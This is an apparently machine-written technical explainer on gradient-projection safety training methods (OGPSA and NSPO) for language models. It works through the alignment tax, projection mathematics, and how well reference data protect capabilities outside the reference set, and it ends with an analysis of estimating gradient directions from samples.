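# How representative must reference data be for gradient-projection safety training to protect unseen capabilities?

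## How gradient-projection safety training works

Gradient-projection safety training is a family of methods for making a large language model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at ordinary work. These methods use a small set of ordinary tasks, the reference data, to estimate which changes to the model's parameters would disturb its existing abilities. They then remove those changes from every safety update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 reference samples for its method, OGPSA, and *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 for its method, NSPO. Unseen capabilities are the many abilities a model already has that no example in the reference data exercises.

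### Safety post-training and the alignment tax

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its abilities. Developers then train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, a stage called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes this stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, skips the second model and trains on pairs of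 preferred and rejected answers. Safety post-training uses the same methods on safety data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals.

The training can cost ability. Ouyang and colleagues saw their model fall behind the original GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a test of commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation, and described the loss as an "alignment tax". Sun and colleagues write it as a difference of two scores:

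Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after safety training. After training on safety data with SFT and then DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 64.33 to 51.94 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. That is a tax of 12.39 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the tax was only 1.36 points. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, the score fell from 3.33 to 0.53, a tax of only 2.80 points but 84% of the original score.

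The size of the tax therefore depends on what one tests, and an ability outside the test suite can disappear without changing the measured tax. The loss is also not inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, treats the tax as a set of measured trade-offs that vary with the training and the test. Projection deals with one cause, interference between the safety update and the parameters that support other abilities. Sun and colleagues also list causes that projection cannot fix, including poor data curation, badly calibrated refusals and optimizer settings.

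### Gradients, subspaces and projection in numbers

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the Qwen model has more than seven billion. A loss measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss, g, is the vector of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Each training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

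Suppose a model has only three parameters. Its gradient on the safety data is g = (1, −2, 2), its gradient on some reference tasks is r = (3, 4, 0), and the learning rate is 0.01. The safety step is then −0.01g = (−0.01, 0.02, −0.02). The step changes a loss by approximately the inner product of the step and that loss's gradient, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The safety loss therefore falls by about 0.09. The interference is the rise in the reference loss, which is about 3 × (−0.01) + 4 × 0.02 = 0.05.

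Projection removes the part of g that causes the reference loss to rise. Scaling r to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The overlap between u and g is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the part of g along u is −u, and subtracting it leaves (1.6, −1.2, 2). A step against this new vector leaves the reference loss unchanged, since 3 × 1.6 − 4 × 1.2 = 0. The safety loss still falls, by 0.08 instead of 0.09. Projection also removes the part of g along u when the overlap is positive, so the method loses the improvement that the safety step would have made on the reference tasks.

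Several reference gradients define a protected subspace, which contains every vector formed by scaling and adding those gradients. One gradient gives a line, and two give a plane unless they are parallel. The projected update must be at right angles to every vector in the protected subspace.

### Origins in continual learning

Researchers developed gradient projection for networks that learn one task after another. These networks tend to lose earlier tasks as they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) stored gradient directions from examples of the old task and removed the components along those directions from every new-task gradient. They used gradients of the network's output scores rather than its loss because the loss gradient of a well-learned example is close to zero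 and holds little information about what to protect.

In their tests on handwritten digits, Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 directions and found diminishing returns beyond that. The network learned five versions of the digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. At the end it still classified 79.5% of the first version correctly, compared with 60.6% after plain training and 93.2% for a network trained on all the versions together. The main drawback was storage, because each direction is as long as the full list of parameters. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that later work turned to more compact approximations for this reason.

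One such approximation is Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), from *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021). A network layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, and the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is an error vector passed back from the next layer. Because every gradient for a layer is built from that layer's inputs, protecting an old task requires only the inputs that the task sends to each layer. GPM runs some samples through the network, collects each layer's inputs in a matrix, and applies singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how much of the inputs lies along them. It keeps the fewest directions that account for a set share of the total, such as 95% or 99%. If M holds these directions as columns, each new gradient G becomes G − GMMᵀ.

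GPM used about 400 times less memory than the older method in one comparison. But the protected subspace grows with each task, and after five dissimilar image datasets it took up 78% of the available gradient space. Saha and colleagues point out that once the space is full, the network cannot learn anything new. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, discusses GPM alongside Adam-NSCL, a closely related method that finds the directions old inputs hardly use and restricts all updates to them. Both methods limit new learning to preserve what the network has already learned.

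### OGPSA, step by step

OGPSA is short for Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment. It resembles the first of these methods, in that it protects gradients of the whole model. The safety data are 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with refusals by GPT-4o-mini as the target answers. The default reference data come from two domains. For helpfulness, Sun and colleagues draw 200 random samples from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with rated answers. For truthfulness they draw 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. Training then goes as follows:

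1. Take a batch from each reference set and compute the gradient of its loss, averaged over the batch. Each domain yields one vector.
2. Turn these vectors into perpendicular directions of length 1 by the Gram-Schmidt procedure. The first gradient only needs scaling. From the second, subtract the part that lies along the first, then scale the remainder. If the remainder is shorter than a small cut-off, discard it as redundant. The directions that survive are the columns of a matrix U.
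3. Compute the safety gradient g on the next batch of safety data and replace it with g − U(Uᵀg). The product Uᵀg lists the overlap of g with each protected direction, and multiplying by U turns the overlaps back into the vector to subtract.
4. Update the parameters with the projected gradient. After K updates, return to the first step and rebuild U, because the reference gradients change as the parameters move.

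In the three-parameter model, let the second reference gradient be (3, 4, 2). Its part along u is (3, 4, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Normalizing the remainder gives the second protected direction, (0, 0, 1). The safety gradient (1, −2, 2) now becomes (1.6, −1.2, 0), which leaves both reference losses unchanged.

The method rebuilds the subspace every K updates, where the refresh period K is 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO. With a batch size of 128, one pass of DPO over the safety data takes about 78 updates, so the method rebuilds the subspace roughly 16 times. Three passes of SFT take about 234 updates, with about eight rebuilds.

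At any moment, the protected subspace has at most two dimensions, in a space of more than seven billion. Each domain contributes only one direction, the average over its samples, so more samples make that direction more accurate, but only another domain can add a third dimension.

Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected gradient lowers the safety loss fastest. They add that this result is local and covers only the chosen reference losses, so it does not guarantee that other abilities are preserved. The method recovered most of the lost instruction-following. After SFT and DPO, the Qwen model scored 63.96 on IFEval with projection, against 51.94 without it and 64.33 before safety training. Its SimpleQA score recovered to 3.03, but its MMLU score was lower with projection (70.64) than without it (72.14).

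### NSPO, step by step

NSPO (Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization), which Niu and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, is closer to GPM and Adam-NSCL because it works on the inputs of each layer. It uses reinforcement learning for safety training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier (Llama-Guard-4-12B) scores them, and the update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. NSPO projects the gradient of this objective, which is called the policy gradient.

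The null space consists of the directions of weight change that leave a layer's output on the reference inputs unchanged. For example, a layer with three inputs, one output and the weights (2, 1, 5) produces 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 on the reference input (1, 2, 0). Adding the change (2, −1, 3) makes the weights (4, 0, 8). The reference input still produces 4, so the change lies in the null space. But the input (0, 0, 1), which was not in the reference data, produced 5 before the change and produces 8 after it.

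To find the null space in a real model, Niu and colleagues run the reference samples through the model before safety training and record each layer's input vector at every token. For each layer, these vectors form the columns of a matrix K with d rows, where d is the width of the layer's input. Because K has one column per token, it is very wide, so they use KKᵀ, a much smaller d by d matrix with the same null space.

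The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each one's eigenvalue measures how strongly the reference inputs point along it. In the small example, KKᵀ has one non-zero eigenvalue, 5, along (1, 2, 0). The free directions are (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the harmless change (2, −1, 3) is the first plus three times the second.

In real models the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so NSPO needs a cut-off. The default eigenvalue threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.0005. NSPO protects every direction with an eigenvalue above it and treats the rest as free. The free eigenvectors make up a matrix Û, and NSPO multiplies each layer's policy gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which keeps only the part in the free directions. If G is the projected gradient, then GK = 0, apart from the small amounts under the threshold, and hence

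(W − ηG)K = WK

The layer's output on the reference inputs stays the same, so the next layer receives the same inputs as before. If the same constraint applies to all the weights that change, the output of every later layer also stays the same. This is why NSPO can compute its projection once, before training starts, while OGPSA has to keep rebuilding its projection.

The default reference data are 1,000 random samples from a mixture of three domains, which Niu and colleagues label common sense, maths and code. The maths samples come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Safety training uses about 11,000 samples, 40% of the PKU-SafeRLHF set. Niu and colleagues prove that the projected gradient is never longer than the original one and that a small enough step along it does not worsen the safety objective. In the experiments, the share of harmful answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HarmBench,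 a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.83% to 0.50%, while its GSM8K score rose from 81.65 to 81.96. The other model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, did somewhat worse on general instructions after training, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 96.15% to 93.23%.

### What each method holds fixed

OGPSA protects a few loss gradients across the whole model, while NSPO protects many input directions in each layer. OGPSA's condition applies to an average gradient, so it can allow updates that harm individual samples. For example, if two reference samples have the gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1), their average is (0, 1). A safety update along the first parameter then satisfies the condition, although it makes one sample worse and the other better by the same amount. NSPO prevents this cancellation because its condition applies to the input at every reference token separately. However, this leaves safety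 training less freedom, since it cannot use a protected direction anywhere in that layer.

The two methods also protect unseen capabilities under different conditions. OGPSA protects a capability to the extent that the capability's own loss gradient lies in the plane spanned by the two reference gradients, whereas NSPO protects it to the extent that its inputs at each layer lie along directions the reference inputs already use. NSPO's condition looks easier to meet, because very different texts share grammar and common words, but a rare skill may depend on directions that ordinary text barely uses.

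A related method, *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses the null space of neutral prompts to limit the correction signals it adds to the model's internal state during generation. Other methods use projection to protect safety from ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one of these, SafeLoRA, which projects fine-tuning updates onto a subspace estimated from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model.

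### How replay and KL penalties differ

Replay was one of two common remedies for the alignment tax before projection. It mixes general data into the training so that the model keeps training on skills it might otherwise lose. Ouyang and colleagues added updates on pretraining text to their reinforcement learning. These updates greatly reduced the drops in public test scores, and contractors liked the answers as much as before.

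Sun and colleagues tried replay on a smaller scale, mixing 10,000 UltraFeedback samples into the safety data. After SFT and DPO, the Qwen model scored 56.93 on IFEval, up from 51.94 without replay. But its score on StrongReject, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, fell from 95.53 to 73.16, while OGPSA scored 97.14. SFT took 4 hours 5 minutes with replay, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes with neither.

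The other remedy is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy. Niu and colleagues object that the frozen copy is the unsafe model, so the penalty works against the safety objective. In their experiments, reinforcement learning without the penalty produced strong safety but a marked loss of general ability. With the penalty, the model kept its general ability but was much less safe. NSPO replaces the penalty with projection and did well on both safety and general ability.

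Sun and colleagues call replay and KL penalties soft constraints. Both let training trade some ability for some safety if that lowers the total loss. Projection forbids this trade in the protected directions, however much safety would gain, and leaves the other directions unconstrained. Replay and KL penalties also have gaps in coverage. The KL penalty in this kind of reinforcement learning applies to answers to the training prompts, which are safety prompts, so it restrains behaviour elsewhere only indirectly. Replay rehearses what is in the mixture, but a large sample of pretraining text covers much more of the long tail of rare skills and facts than a few hundred chosen tasks can.

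### The question of coverage

Both projection methods use only the reference data to constrain a safety update, but users also care about capabilities those data don't cover. In the three-parameter model, suppose that an unseen capability has the loss gradient (−4, 3, 0). The original safety step raises its loss by 0.10. Projecting the step against both reference gradients protects the reference tasks, but the projected step still raises this capability's loss by 0.10.

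People use models in varied enough ways that gaps in the reference data are a practical concern. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models, 45.6% asked for open-ended text and 11.2% for brainstorming. Classification and questions about a given text, which are common in public test sets, made up only 3.5% and 2.6%. They concluded that public datasets do not reflect how people use the models. OGPSA and NSPO both take their reference data from public datasets. GSM8K is used both as a source of reference samples and to test whether capabilities survived training, so a good score on it is evidence about a domain that the reference data cover. No study so far has directly measured how well rare skills are protected when the reference data leave them out.

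Suppose that none of the n reference samples, drawn from m domains, exercises a particular capability. For a fixed model, safety dataset and projection method, the question is how much more of that capability the model keeps than it would after the same safety training without projection, and how this difference changes as n and m grow or as the capability becomes rarer.

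## What projection guarantees for a capability outside the reference set

If the reference data omit a capability, projection protects it only to the extent that its gradient lies in the protected subspace. This protection can be calculated exactly for one small training step. The guarantee is weaker over a whole training run because gradients change as the model's parameters change.

### The effect of one projected step

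Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_u the gradient of the loss on an unseen capability. With U again holding the protected directions as its columns, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector inside the protected subspace, and Q = I − UUᵀ keeps the part outside it. A projected safety step is −ηQg_s. To first order, meaning for a step so small that the gradients hardly change, it alters the loss on the unseen capability by

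ΔL_u ≈ −η⟨g_u, Qg_s⟩ = −η⟨Qg_u, Qg_s⟩

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The two forms are equal because projecting a vector twice gives the same result as projecting it once. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|ΔL_u| ≤ η‖Qg_u‖‖Qg_s‖

Only ‖Qg_u‖ depends on the capability. The uncovered share, ‖Qg_u‖²/‖g_u‖², is the fraction of the capability's squared gradient norm that lies outside the protected subspace. If this share is 0, the step leaves the capability intact to first order, even though no reference sample exercises it, and if it is 1, projection gives the capability no protection.

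The largest possible damage is proportional to the square root of the uncovered share of the squared norm, so it falls more slowly than that share. With 90% of the squared norm covered, it is still 32% of what it would be with no coverage, and with 99% covered it is 10%.

The three-parameter model had an unseen capability with the gradient (−4, 3, 0), which is perpendicular to both reference gradients. Its uncovered share is 1, so the bound is 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.10, which equals the rise in its loss. The damage reached the bound because only one free direction remained, so Qg_u and Qg_s had to lie along the same line. A real model has billions of free directions, and two random directions in seven billion dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. If gradients were random, safety training would barely affect other abilities, but the 12-point drop on IFEval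 after ordinary safety training suggests that gradients are not random.

### How projection can do harm

The plain safety step, without projection, changes the unseen loss by −η⟨g_u, g_s⟩. This splits into a part inside the protected subspace and a part outside it:

−η⟨Pg_u, Pg_s⟩ − η⟨Qg_u, Qg_s⟩

Projection removes the part of the safety step that lies inside the protected subspace and keeps the rest. It therefore helps an unseen capability when the safety gradient and the capability's gradient oppose each other inside that subspace. When they agree there, the removed part would have improved the capability, and projection loses that improvement.

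Suppose there is a single reference direction (1, 0, 0), with g_u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and g_s = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The two gradients are perpendicular, so a step without projection leaves the unseen loss unchanged to first order. The change in the first parameter lowers the loss by η/2, and the change in the second raises it by η/2. Projection turns g_s into (0, −1, 0)/√2, which removes the helpful change and keeps the harmful one, so the unseen loss rises by η/2. The capability ends up worse off than with no projection, even though the reference direction covers half of its squared gradient.

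In this example the plain safety step would also have improved the reference task, so one possible fix is to project only when the step would make a reference task worse. That rule avoids the harm here but fails if the first entries of g_u and g_s are both negative. The plain step then raises the reference loss, so the rule applies the projection and the unseen loss again rises by η/2. This can happen when the unseen capability competes with the reference task, so that steps that hurt one help the other.

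Sun and colleagues' results may contain a case of such harm, since the Qwen model scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU with projection than without it. But they report no error bars, and a difference of that size could be noise.

### Angles between subspaces

If θ is the angle between g_u and the protected subspace, the covered share is cos²θ and the uncovered share is sin²θ. In the example of harm, θ is 45 degrees.

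A capability such as translation involves many examples, whose gradients span a subspace. Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to all those already chosen. If the columns of V form an orthonormal basis for the span of the capability's gradients, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

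The largest angle between a capability's gradients and the protected subspace determines the worst case. A capability may be well covered on average and still include examples whose gradients lie almost entirely outside that subspace. If a capability's gradients span more dimensions than the protected subspace has, at least one direction in their span is completely uncovered. OGPSA protects at most two dimensions at a time, so this is true of every capability whose gradients span three or more.

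*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) uses the same geometry to compare safety with capability. Young assumes that a model represents features as linear directions and defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace, which is cos² of the angle between them when the safety direction has length 1. Young proves that this angle determines the best trade-offs available between safety and capability. A method that uses only reference data has to estimate the capability subspace, and the uncovered share measures what the estimate misses.

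### The version for layer inputs

NSPO protects input directions in each layer, so its guarantee takes a different form. Let ΔW be the total change to a layer's weights and x an input vector that the unseen capability sends to that layer. Here Q is the matrix that keeps the free input directions, written ÛÛᵀ earlier. Every update has been multiplied by Q, so ΔW = ΔWQ, and therefore

‖ΔWx‖ = ‖ΔWQx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖‖Qx‖

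where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch a vector of length 1. In the earlier example of a single layer, the reference input was (1, 2, 0) and the weight change was (2, −1, 3). The new input (1, 2, 0.1) differs from the reference input only by 0.1 in the third entry. Its output changes by 0.3, within the bound of 0.37.

The two versions are closely related because, for one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is an error vector times the input. The uncovered share of that gradient therefore equals the uncovered share of the input, ‖Qx‖²/‖x‖². The layer version needs no first-order approximation, so it holds for a change of any size.

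However, it treats the input x as fixed, and in a deep network this is true only of the reference inputs. Suppose that changes in earlier layers have already shifted an unseen input from x to x + e. The output of the next layer then changes by

ΔWx + (W + ΔW)e

Projection limits the first term. The second term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the method does not limit how much W amplifies that error. Niu and colleagues conclude from the unchanged outputs on the reference data that their update does not degrade the model's general capabilities. This conclusion follows for the reference inputs, but for other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the reference inputs at every layer.

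### Why more samples from the same domains cannot close the gap

More samples reduce the noise in the estimated directions, but they do not fix a coverage error, which occurs when the reference domains lack some of the needed directions. As the number of samples n grows, OGPSA's protected subspace converges to the span of the m domains' true mean gradients. The length of the part of g_u outside that span does not depend on n. For the capability with the gradient (−4, 3, 0), a million more samples of the two reference tasks would still leave the uncovered share at 1.

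A new domain adds a direction to the reference subspace. If u is the part of the new mean gradient that is perpendicular to the existing subspace, scaled to length 1, the uncovered share falls by ⟨g_u, u⟩²/‖g_u‖². Adding a domain can increase the actual damage even though the uncovered share never rises. In the example of harm, going from no reference direction to one halved the uncovered share but increased the damage from zero to η/2.

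NSPO benefits from additional samples for longer, because each sample can add new input directions and the method doesn't average them away. More samples stop helping once they cover every input direction the domain uses. For example, adding more school word problems will not supply the input directions of a script or notation that never appears in them.

### When varied tasks cover a new one

There may be a more favourable case, in which a limited number of varied tasks covers all the others. The theory of transfer learning gives conditions for it. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyse t training tasks that share a representation, a function that turns each input into r numbers. Each task then applies its own simpler function to those numbers. A learner estimates the representation from n samples of each training task, and afterwards learns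 a new task from m samples. Up to logarithmic factors, its excess error on the new task is at most about

(1/ν) √((C_rep + t·C_task)/(nt)) + √(C_task/m)

Here C_rep and C_task measure the complexity of the possible representations and task functions. The number ν measures task diversity, which is high when any representation that works well on the training tasks must also work well on every new task. If no training task uses some direction of the representation, the learner cannot tell whether it has that direction right, so it cannot transfer anything to a task that depends on that direction. When the task functions are linear, each task corresponds to a vector of r numbers, and diversity requires the training tasks' vectors to span all r dimensions, which takes at least r tasks.

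*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result under two conditions. The task vectors must cover every direction of the representation, and the inputs of the training tasks (or of a constant fraction of them) must cover every direction that the new task's inputs use. The error bound grows as this input coverage weakens.

In both results, extra samples help more once the tasks are diverse, because the error then falls with the total number of samples across all tasks. Without such conditions, extra samples can be useless. Du and colleagues cite an example by Maurer and others (2016) in which tasks are drawn at random from one distribution, and even unlimited samples per task leave an error that depends on the number of tasks. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt, gives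 a similar warning about having many samples but few tasks. In its experiments, however, transfer could work with a fairly small number of tasks, and it worked better when the new task was close to the training tasks.

These theorems are about learning a new task from some samples of it, whereas projection has to protect an existing ability without any samples of it. The geometry carries over if we make the strong assumption that the gradients of all capabilities lie in a common r-dimensional subspace. If the reference gradients span that subspace, the uncovered share of every capability is zero, including those that nobody thought to test. If they span only part of it, some possible capability is completely uncovered.

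The assumption is doubtful for OGPSA on language models, because two averaged gradients can span the common subspace only if its dimension r is at most 2. Sun and colleagues justify a small subspace by citing evidence that fine-tuning works within few effective dimensions. But that evidence is about how few directions are enough to learn one task, and different tasks may need different directions.

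NSPO comes closer to meeting the condition because its 1,000 reference samples contain many more tokens than the few thousand input dimensions of a layer in a model this size. But Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks share one distribution of inputs, which is false for a model used on poetry, tax forms and Python. The weaker condition of Du and colleagues is plausible for an unseen task in ordinary English, but much less plausible for one in a rare language.

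Whether a reference set can protect rare skills depends on how they relate to common ones. If a rare skill mostly recombines operations that common tasks use, r stays small and a varied reference set could protect it. If each rare skill or fact has some direction of its own, r grows with the number of rare skills and facts, and any reference set of practical size misses most of those directions. The theorems hold for a given r, so they don't establish which case is true.

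### What wider protection costs

Protecting as many directions as possible could avoid the problem, but it can also remove more of the safety gradient. The share that survives is ‖Qg_s‖²/‖g_s‖². To first order, this is also the fraction of safety progress that remains, because a projected step lowers the safety loss by η‖Qg_s‖² instead of η‖g_s‖². In the three-parameter model, the share falls from 100% to 89% with one reference gradient and to 44% with two. A third independent reference gradient would reduce it to zero.

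Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *SplitLoRA* how much progress on a new task survives projection when image models learn a sequence of tasks. If k of d directions are unprotected and the new task's update is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected fraction is k/d. By this rule, GPM would have kept about 22% of its progress after its protected subspace had filled 78% of the space. OGPSA, which protects two directions, would lose almost none.

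The assumption of uniform directions does not fit safety training. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that safety gradients concentrate in a few directions, and that the gradient from a single refusal example closely approximates the gradient from a full batch. The number of protected directions then matters less than whether they overlap with those few. A large protected subspace could leave safety training almost untouched if it has little overlap with them, but even one protected direction could remove much of the training if it lies close to them. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), which applies projection to ordinary reinforcement learning, gives a guaranteed rate of improvement for two conflicting gradients that scales with sin² of the angle between them. Little progress is therefore guaranteed when the gradients are nearly opposite.

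Researchers disagree about whether safety and general capabilities occupy separate subspaces in language models. *LSSF* (2026) extracts the main components of the weight changes associated with safety and adds them back to models that have lost their safety through fine-tuning. It reports that these components form a small subspace isolated from general capabilities. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that subspaces that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations.

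The alignment tax suggests that safety training and other abilities share at least some directions. If safety training moved only in directions that no other ability used, it would cause little interference for projection to fix. A small safety subspace can still overlap with a larger capability subspace by lying entirely inside it. Niu and colleagues found that with more reference samples, their models kept more general ability but became less safe. They attribute this trade-off to the smaller null space.

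A developer could make up for lost progress with more steps or a higher learning rate, but this also increases the damage in uncovered directions. Suppose that the projected step is enlarged until it lowers the safety loss as much as the plain step did. The bound on the damage to an unseen capability, relative to the bound without projection, is then

√(uncovered share of the capability / surviving share of the safety gradient)

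At equal safety, projection therefore improves the worst case only if the capability's uncovered share is smaller than the surviving share of the safety gradient. When both reference gradients are protected in the three-parameter model, the uncovered share is 1 and the surviving share is 4/9, so the worst-case loss increase is 1.5 times that of the plain step. The actual increase in the unseen loss is 0.225, compared with 0.10 for the plain step, because projection needs a larger step to reach the same safety. For OGPSA the surviving share is probably close to 1, so the step would need little enlargement. The surviving share matters more for methods that protect a large part of the parameter space.

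### Limits of the first-order argument

All of the formulas for gradients assume small steps. A more exact account adds a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If L limits that rate, the bound on the damage from one step becomes

η‖Qg_u‖‖Qg_s‖ + (L/2)η²‖Qg_s‖²

The second term remains even when the uncovered share is zero. Qiu and colleagues' bound for old tasks has a similar term, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* has to control curvature separately to get a guarantee for finite steps along its projected directions.

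Curvature matters most when many steps go in the same direction. Suppose the reference loss near the current parameters is θ₁ + 5θ₂². At the starting point (0, 0) its gradient is (1, 0), so projection doesn't restrict movement along θ₂. A step of 0.01 along θ₂ raises the loss by only 0.0005. After 100 such steps, θ₂ is 1 and the loss has risen by 5, which is 10,000 times the increase from one step.

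Recomputing the subspace reduces this error. After ten steps the gradient in the example is (1, 1), and a new projection would block part of any further movement along θ₂. Sun and colleagues found that a subspace computed only once protected factual accuracy much less well than one that was recomputed. Even with recomputation, the directions are always somewhat out of date between refreshes. NSPO keeps its original projection throughout, but the inputs from unseen tasks shift during training, so a capability well covered at the start may be less well covered later.

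Another difficulty is that OGPSA uses gradients of the loss, whose mean is close to zero near a minimum, where the model already does the task well. Farajtabar and colleagues used gradients of the network's outputs for this reason. Near a minimum, the first-order formula predicts almost no damage from any step, and the remaining reference gradient may be mostly sampling noise or a difference in style between the model's answers and the reference answers.

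Near a minimum, the damage depends on curvature. *The Geometry of Forgetting* studies the opposite case, in which further fine-tuning erodes a model's safety, and gives the loss from an update δ as ½δᵀFδ to second order. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of parameter change affects the model's output probabilities. The same expression can describe damage to an unseen capability if F is computed on that capability's examples. The damage then depends on how much of F lies outside the protected subspace, and a mean gradient can be a poor guide to this. For the earlier pair of sample gradients, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the mean points only along the second parameter, whereas the average of their outer products, a common approximation to F, gives both parameters equal weight.

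The optimizer can also undo the projection. The proofs assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. The resulting update may no longer be perpendicular to the protected directions. On the first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own absolute value, so only the signs remain. In the three-parameter model, the safety gradient (1, −2, 2) and its projection (1.6, −1.2, 2) both become (1, −1, 1), so the projection has no effect and the first reference loss rises by 0.01 either way. On later steps the running estimates blend many gradients and the two updates differ, but the rescaling can still give the projected update a component along protected directions. AdamW also averages recent gradients, so for a while after a refresh it still uses gradients projected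 with the old subspace.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also acts in protected directions. Sun and colleagues set it to zero. Niu and colleagues use 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.000001, which in AdamW would shrink the weights by about 0.001% over 1,000 steps, too little to matter. Rescaling is the more serious problem, but applying Q to the optimizer's finished update instead of to the gradient is a simple fix. In the example, this changes the update from (1, −1, 1) to (1.12, −0.84, 1), which is again perpendicular to the reference gradient (3, 4, 0). The update is no longer the steepest safe direction that Sun and colleagues' proof describes, but it leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order.

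## How many samples it takes to estimate the protected directions

The guarantees for projection assume that the protected directions are known. In practice, a method estimates them from a few hundred or a thousand samples, and errors in the estimate leave part of the intended directions unprotected from safety updates. OGPSA and NSPO need different amounts of data because OGPSA estimates one average gradient per domain, while NSPO estimates a large set of input directions for every layer. A random sample may also contain no examples of rare skills.

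### Estimating one average gradient

Let ḡ be the true mean gradient of a reference domain, and let ĝ be the average over n samples. The gradients of single examples scatter around ḡ with a covariance matrix Σ. Its trace, tr(Σ), is their total variance, the expected squared distance between one example's gradient and ḡ. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, divide this variance by the squared length of the mean to get the gradient noise scale:

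B = tr(Σ)/‖ḡ‖²

They use it to predict how large a training batch is worth using, but it also determines how well a sample average points in the right direction. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n. The remaining noise has a mean of zero, so it lengthens the estimate without changing its expected overlap with ḡ:

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖ḡ‖²(1 + B/n)

The squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and ḡ is their squared inner product divided by the product of their squared lengths. The expected inner product is ‖ḡ‖², and hence

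cos² ≈ ‖ḡ‖⁴ / (‖ḡ‖² × ‖ḡ‖²(1 + B/n)) = 1/(1 + B/n)

Suppose ḡ has length 5 and the total variance is 5,000. The noise scale is then 5,000/25 = 200. The noise in an average over 200 samples has an expected squared length of 25, the same as ḡ, so the squared cosine is about 0.5. The table gives the value for other cases.

| Samples (n) | B = 20 | B = 200 | B = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
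| 200 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

A squared cosine of 0.9 needs n = 9B, and 0.99 needs n = 99B.

The formula is an approximation that assumes the noise spreads over many directions, so that little of it lies along ḡ and the length of ĝ varies little between samples. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) derives the matching formula for the expected cosine, 1/√(1 + B/n) for an unbiased estimate, and bounds its error. The paper also tests the formula on small networks that control a simulated pendulum and running robot, using very large samples to find the true gradient. The median error in the cosine was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for the robot. It was larger for small batches, reaching 0.047 for the pendulum with a batch size of 16.

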